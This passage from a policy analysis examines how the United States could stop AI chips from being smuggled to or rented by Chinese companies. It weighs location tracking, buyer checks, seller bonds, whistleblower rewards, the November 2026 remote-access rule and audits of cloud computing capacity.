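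Congress has not promised looser export rules in exchange for tracking, though. Under the June amendment, Commerce's report would include any recommendations for loosening the rules on chips with security mechanisms, but Commerce would not have to adopt them. If it kept the licence requirement and added tracking, foreign buyers would bear the burden of both. Tying tracking to looser rules would make the Act easier to defend abroad. CSIS goes further and recommends voluntary checks in exchange for easier access to chips, after an independent review by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. Front companies would stay out of a purely voluntary system, so refusing the checks would need to have some consequence.

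Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, argues that the bill is too weak. "Periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. Under the June wording, even an audit like the one Company-1 allegedly passed with dummy servers could count as a security mechanism, unless Commerce set a higher standard.

Commerce could fix this in its rule by requiring short notice, random selection and a test that the chips work. The word "periodic" allows all three. But companies will press for convenient audits when Commerce writes the rule, and Congress could have written these requirements into the text.

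Rehman's second complaint is that the requirements could take too long to arrive. The first might not apply until December 2027. Commerce could then take two years to study stronger mechanisms and another two to require them, which would delay those until the end of 2030. In the worst case, smugglers would have another year with no new checks. Rehman acknowledges that these are the latest permitted dates and wants the public to press Commerce to act sooner. Faster action is realistic for timed signals, since Nvidia already has working software, but less so for audits, because BIS has so few officers.

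Foster evidently also thinks the Act does not go far enough. He plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate and to have that licence checked before they could connect. That would revive the dispute over remote disabling, which the current bill's drafters have tried to avoid.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer in 2025 that location verification only made sense if the US government cared about restricting China's access to chips, a context he said "may not exist for much longer". A few months later, the administration opened the way for H200 sales to China.

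Those sales weaken the case for tracking the H200, but not for tracking the Blackwell chips that Commerce still expects to keep out of China. Commerce could therefore apply its strictest checks to Blackwell chips in high-risk countries.

The defence bill also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to stop Commerce from loosening the Blackwell controls by barring sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If both measures became law in December 2026, the ban would last until at least June 2028, but the tracking rule might not arrive until December 2027, so the guaranteed overlap could be as short as six months. After that, the value of tracking would depend on whether the administration still wanted to keep these chips out of China.

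A location check would be much less useful for H200s that China imports lawfully. A licensed chip can legally be in Shanghai, so Commerce would need a list of licensed serial numbers to tell it from a smuggled one. Commerce would also need landmark servers inside China to detect that someone had moved the chip from Tencent to a military laboratory, and Beijing would have good reason to refuse them.

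## Checking buyers and cloud users, and making sellers answerable

Most of the alleged smugglers got their servers by lying to a seller about who they were. Better checks on buyers could therefore stop some diversions before anything ships, which tracking cannot do. But a seller profits from every order it approves and is seldom penalized for a mistake, so it needs a reason to check buyers properly. Chinese companies can also rent time over the internet on chips that never leave the approved address.

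### What a stronger check would examine

Exporters' know-your-customer (KYC) checks consist mostly of collecting documents. According to Avellar and Grunewald, exporters usually ask for the buyer's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements, and some also compare these with the local business register. A front company can often supply everything requested, because it may well be properly registered and have a real address.

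For high-risk orders, Avellar and Grunewald would have the seller find out who controls the buyer. The seller would collect the names of the buyer's parent companies, subsidiaries, directors, large shareholders and ultimate beneficial owners, and the share each owner holds. It would also ask where the chips will run and what for. Software would then search corporate filings for links to companies on the government's restricted lists, such as BIS's Entity List of organisations subject to special licence requirements. Finally, the seller would send BIS a signed form confirming that it had verified the owners and resolved any red flags.

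The licence requirement depends on where the buyer or its parent company is headquartered, so a seller dealing with a company in Singapore, for example, needs to know who owns it to know which rules apply. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that a rule from November 2023 still covers the foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule had left this in doubt.

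Outsiders can sometimes trace these links, as C4ADS did for Megaspeed. The signed form would also help, because making a false statement to BIS is itself an offence, and that may be easier to prove than what a seller knew about its customer's plans.

Avellar and Grunewald nonetheless rate enhanced KYC only "medium". The software needs accurate data, and ownership records in some countries are old or incomplete. A smuggler can also order through a company whose ownership raises no suspicion, as Liaw allegedly tried to do with the Japanese company. And a check made before the sale can't show whether the buyer will later resell the servers.

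Customer checks also depend on the seller being honest. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing a customer's stated use of the chips with its line of business. They rate this check "low" because a smuggler can set up or buy a company in a plausible trade. It should still have exposed the Florida property company that bought AI chips. But prosecutors charged the owner of the electronics business that sold the chips with being part of the conspiracy, and a better form would not have stopped him from selling them.

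Thorough checks also cost small buyers proportionately more. If a check cost $5,000, a hypothetical figure, it would add 2.5 per cent to the price of a $200,000 server but almost nothing to a $40 million order. Limiting full checks to high-risk orders therefore seems right, provided that a new company placing many small orders counts as high risk.

### Selling only to approved operators

BIS could go further and allow large sales abroad only to data centre operators it had approved in advance. It already has a voluntary scheme of this kind, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened to data centres. Once BIS has approved an operator, American exporters can ship to it under a general authorisation instead of applying for a licence each time. In return, the operator has to meet strict standards for physical security and cybersecurity,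 according to *Export License Exception Expanded*. Unlike a KYC check, the operator's inventory logs and regular reports also keep BIS informed after the sale.

Dishonest operators can avoid the present scheme by not seeking approval. An unapproved buyer can still apply for an ordinary licence, or buy without one in a country where the chips don't require it. Mandatory approval would remove both options for large orders.

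The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to such a system. It provided for "universal" and "national" validated end users. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes their security duties. Companies from the United States and its close allies could get universal status and then build data centres in most of the world. National status covered a single country. Other large buyers would have competed for licences within a quota for their country.

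The chip industry disliked nearly everything about the rule. SIA (2025) called it "poorly calibrated" and objected that it imposed worldwide licensing and national quotas regardless of cluster size, on consumer products as well as data-centre chips. These are good arguments against that rule, but much weaker against a requirement that covers only large purchases of data-centre chips and has no quotas.

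Even that narrower requirement would have applied to Company-1 and Megaspeed, the two largest alleged cases. It would miss the single-server shipments that C4ADS found, and smugglers could avoid it by splitting their orders. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer in most countries acquire the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year under a lighter procedure, so ten front companies could have bought about 17,000. BIS would have to set a lower limit and check whether apparently separate buyers had the same owners.

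The larger harm is probably to competition. Five American companies already hold most of the world's AI computing power, and they have the lawyers and security staff to win approval quickly. A new cloud company in Malaysia might have to wait months, or rent from the companies it hoped to compete with. BIS already exempts qualifying American-owned buyers from its November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. Approval based on published security standards would be fairer than an exemption based on nationality, but BIS would need more staff to run it.

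### Why higher penalties may not be enough

Suppose a reseller receives a $40 million order for 200 servers and expects to make $4 million on it. The reseller thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the buyer is a front, but it might lose the sale if it asks more questions. If it asks nothing and no obvious red flag appears, it makes its $4 million, and BIS will struggle to show that the reseller had "knowledge" of a diversion.

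The maximum civil penalty is twice the transaction's value, which here would be $80 million, or 20 times the profit. With a 30 per cent chance of diversion, the expected penalty would cancel out the profit even if the seller had only a one-in-six chance of having to pay after a diversion (30 per cent × one-sixth × $80 million = $4 million). If Congress doubled the maximum, a one-in-twelve chance would be enough.

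A higher maximum penalty could deter a seller that leaves evidence of what it knew, but it would do little to deter one that has carefully avoided learning anything, because that seller's chance of having to pay is close to zero. A small reseller may also be unable to pay even the current penalty. Penalising sellers for skipping a required check, whether or not anyone diverted the chips, would probably do more, because BIS would have to prove only that the check was missing.

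### Independent auditors

Auditors could check whether sellers had vetted their customers. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit private firms to review exporters' KYC work. A report would be required for every customer that buys more than a set number of chips in twelve months. It would cover the customer's owners, its sites, the results of the list searches, and any red flags and how the seller resolved them.

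A seller could avoid scrutiny by not reporting that a customer had crossed the limit. BIS's software would therefore compare the reports with licences and shipping records and flag any large customers that sellers had not reported. Officers would read the high-risk reports themselves. This would suit an agency with few staff, although BIS's record with overdue end-use checks suggests that the software would need a lot of work.

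An audit makes it harder for a seller to profit from ignorance about its customers. Once an auditor has written that nobody can confirm a customer's lease, the seller has that finding in its files. If it ships anyway and the servers go to China, prosecutors can show the finding to a jury.

Sellers would probably choose and pay their auditors, so lenient auditors would win more business. The "friendly" auditor who allegedly inspected Company-1 was a Supermicro employee. An outside auditor would have had less reason to please Chang, but might still have wanted to keep Supermicro as a client. BIS could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors at random and repeating a sample of their inspections. Auditors would also have less reason to be lenient if they could lose their accreditation, and with it all their other clients.

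### Bonds that the seller forfeits

A surety bond would make the seller pay if its chips were diverted, regardless of what it knew. Before shipping, the seller would buy the bond from a surety, usually an insurance company, which would promise to pay the government a fixed sum if the chips went to China. The surety would then recover that sum from the seller. American importers already post bonds to guarantee that they will pay customs duties.

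The $40 million order shows how large a bond would have to be. Suppose, again using invented figures, that half of all diversions are discovered, and that a thorough check of the buyer costs $100,000 and exposes two-thirds of front companies.

With an $8 million bond, a seller that doesn't check its buyer forfeits an average of $1.2 million (30 per cent × 50 per cent × $8 million), which leaves $2.8 million of its profit. A seller that checks will turn down the order 20 per cent of the time, so its average profit falls to $3.2 million. There is still a 10 per cent chance that the buyer is a front that passed the check, so the seller also forfeits an average of $0.4 million. After paying for the check, it is left with $2.7 million.

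| Size of bond | Expected gain from looking away | Expected gain from checking |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.0 million | $3.1 million |
| $8 million | $2.8 million | $2.7 million |
| $16 million | $1.6 million | $2.3 million |

Checking becomes the better choice for the seller once the bond exceeds $9 million, a little under a quarter of the order's value. The bond would have to be almost $27 million to make the unchecked order unprofitable. A bond can therefore change a seller's behaviour even when it is much too small to stop the trade, and an honest buyer still gets its servers.

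Better detection would allow a smaller bond. If 90 per cent of diversions were detected, perhaps because the chips were subject to location checks, the break-even point would fall from $9 million to $5 million. Without such evidence, BIS might seldom be able to show that chips had been diverted, and the bond would rarely pay out. BIS could instead require the seller to prove that the chips were still in place, but a seller often cannot compel its customer's customer to allow an inspection.

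The surety would have reason to be careful, because the seller might go bankrupt before repaying it. It would presumably charge more, or refuse, to cover a sale to an unknown company founded last year. If Supermicro had posted bonds on a quarter of Company-1's $2.5 billion of purchases, sureties would have had about $625 million at risk, and one might well have sent its own inspector to switch on the servers.

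The same caution among sureties would hurt honest small resellers, because sureties usually want collateral from companies with few assets. The bond would also have to last as long as the chips were worth smuggling, perhaps several years, unless BIS released it after a run of successful location checks or moved it to the next owner on resale. And a salesperson on commission loses nothing when the company forfeits its bond. Liaw and Chang are accused of deceiving their own employer's compliance staff. A bond would give such an employer more reason to supervise its senior people, but it might not deter them from smuggling.

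### Paying people to report diversions

Whistleblower rewards give employees a direct incentive to report violations. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would pay people whose original information leads BIS to fine a violator. They would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected, according to the Office of Senator Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*. BIS would have to set up a secure website for reports, and a fund financed by export-control fines would cover the rewards and the programme's running costs.

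According to the Office of Senator Warner (2026), the bill excludes known terrorists and criminals, and federal employees acting within their official duties. PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a summary of the House version, adds that the fine must exceed $1 million and that non-US citizens can claim. Foreign eligibility matters a great deal because the freight and warehouse workers who see servers being repacked are mostly in Asia. The bill would also let employees sue over retaliation, although a warehouse worker in Malaysia might find that right hard to use.

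If BIS collected the maximum $80 million on the invented order, the informant would get $8 million to $24 million, at least twice the seller's profit from the sale. A seller that ignored warning signs would have to trust every employee who noticed them to stay silent. Sun allegedly wanted about 100 people to help prepare for one audit of dummy servers, and any of them could have reported it.

IAPS's *Issue Brief* expects the programme to pay for itself. It is modelled on a scheme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, that has helped to generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade. That record is encouraging, but the SEC often fines large companies that can pay, whereas a smuggler's front company may have no money to share. Rewards should therefore work best on employees of server makers, distributors and established cloud companies.

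Whistleblower rewards look like the cheapest of these measures, and they need no new technology or foreign government's consent. They would bring more tips to an agency that says it already has more leads than it can handle, but a tip about a named warehouse this week is more useful to an investigator than another thousand shipping records. An anonymous tip led to the Singapore fraud case without any reward.

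On 20 May 2026, the Senate took up a substitute text, which congress.wiki (2026) reproduces, and passed the bill unanimously. The bill was pending in the House in June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) lists three chip measures in the December defence bill. This bill is not among them, so it probably still needs its own vote.

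### Renting chips instead of moving them

Inspections and location checks cannot show that a Chinese company is renting a chip in Malaysia, because the chip is where it is supposed to be.

Renting may well supply more computing power than smuggling does. ChinaTalk estimates that just over a million H100e are rented abroad, more than twice its figure for smuggled chips. The rental estimate is no more reliable than the smuggling one, but even its low end exceeds the smuggling figure.

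A cloud company can cut off a customer's access to rented chips in minutes, whereas nobody has recovered a smuggled server from Shenzhen. But until November 2026, cloud companies generally had no legal duty to cut customers off, because BIS had long held that remote computing was not an export.

### The rule of November 2026

The new rule controls the supply of chips to data centres that serve Chinese customers. According to Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an AI chip needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use it to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in an embargoed country or Macau, or to their subsidiaries. China is by far the most important of the embargoed countries. BIS reviews applications case by case.

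"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, which would take 750 H100s about five months. A company willing to wait that long could therefore train a model of that size within the limit, though today's leading models need far more computing.

Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot split a large cluster on paper. But a Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of five unrelated providers without any provider crossing the limit. That would be awkward for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well enough for running finished models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's introduction to the rule refers to "an entity" in one place and "companies"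 in another, so it is unclear whether two Chinese customers with 500 chips each count together. If they do, keeping all the estimated rented capacity below the limit would take almost 1,400 separate data centres, so the rule should affect most of that capacity.

Under the rule, an operator that lawfully bought its chips for Malaysian customers also needs a licence once it starts supplying large amounts of computing power to a Chinese one. Operators that were already doing so when the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips.

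Data centres and exporters must now investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, but BIS's overstretched officers will have to enforce it.

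One large exemption covers "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose videos or products for users. BIS argues that these do not pose the same threat to national security. That is reasonable for the systems themselves, and the exemption spares much ordinary business, but the chips that recommend videos can also train language models. A company such as ByteDance does both kinds of work, and its cloud provider may find it hard to tell which one is running.

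The rule may not apply to data centres in the United States, because chips that stay in the country are not exported. American companies there have a narrower duty. BIS has said that Americans may need a licence to help train AI models if they know the work will support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction for a company from an embargoed country. In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). Reporting would be voluntary, so the bill would mainly help companies that already wanted to cooperate.

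The Remote Access Security Act would do more by giving BIS explicit power to regulate remote access when it threatens national security or foreign policy. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the Act was still before Congress in July 2026. It is not among the three chip measures that AIAIAI.FYI lists in the defence bill.

Explicit power would put the controls on firmer legal ground. The law firm Wiley says in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the November rule narrows but does not wholly reverse BIS's old position on remote computing. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule. Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier data centre deals "contestable".

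Tang and Tran warned that a strict rule on renting could also make smuggling more profitable if controls on diversion stay weak, because some companies that can no longer rent may turn to the grey market.

### Auditing capacity without reading customers' data

To enforce the limit, officials need to know how many chips each customer uses. Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits", in which a cloud company reports twice a year on the computing it has supplied to each large customer. An auditor then checks the report against records the company already keeps: logs of which chips it assigned to whom, bills, and measurements of how busy the chips were. None of these records contains the customer's model or data.

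The calculation is simple:

total computing = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed used × seconds in use × number of chips

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If a customer ran 1,000 of them for 30 days at 40 per cent of that speed, the total would be about 10^24 operations. The auditor would add up all the customers' chip-hours and compare the sum with the company's total billing. Power consumption provides another check, since chips the company calls idle should not draw full power.

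The total measures how much computing a customer has done, which helps show whether it could have trained a large model. The November rule limits capacity, so an auditor checking compliance needs only the number of chips available to Chinese-owned customers at one time. If the logs showed 900 H100s, their total processing performance would be about 14 million, and the operator would need a licence.

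Customers may still object, because even bills and usage logs reveal something about a company's plans. For example, a sudden rise to 10,000 chips suggests that the company is training a new model. Avellar and Grunewald would audit only heavy users in high-risk places. Independent auditors could keep the detailed records and tell BIS only about customers above the limit.

A customer could avoid the audits by dividing its work among several cloud providers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share warning signs, much as American banks may share information about suspected money laundering. The providers would have to agree on how to identify customers, since the same Chinese company might use a different subsidiary's name at each one.

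Capacity records also cannot show what the chips were used for. The exemption for recommender systems depends on that use, so an operator that claims it will have to take its customer's word or look more closely at the work. The records don't identify the end user either. A Singapore company with local owners could rent 5,000 chips and secretly resell the time to a laboratory in Beijing. The cloud provider would then need to know its customer's customer, the same problem server makers have with resellers.
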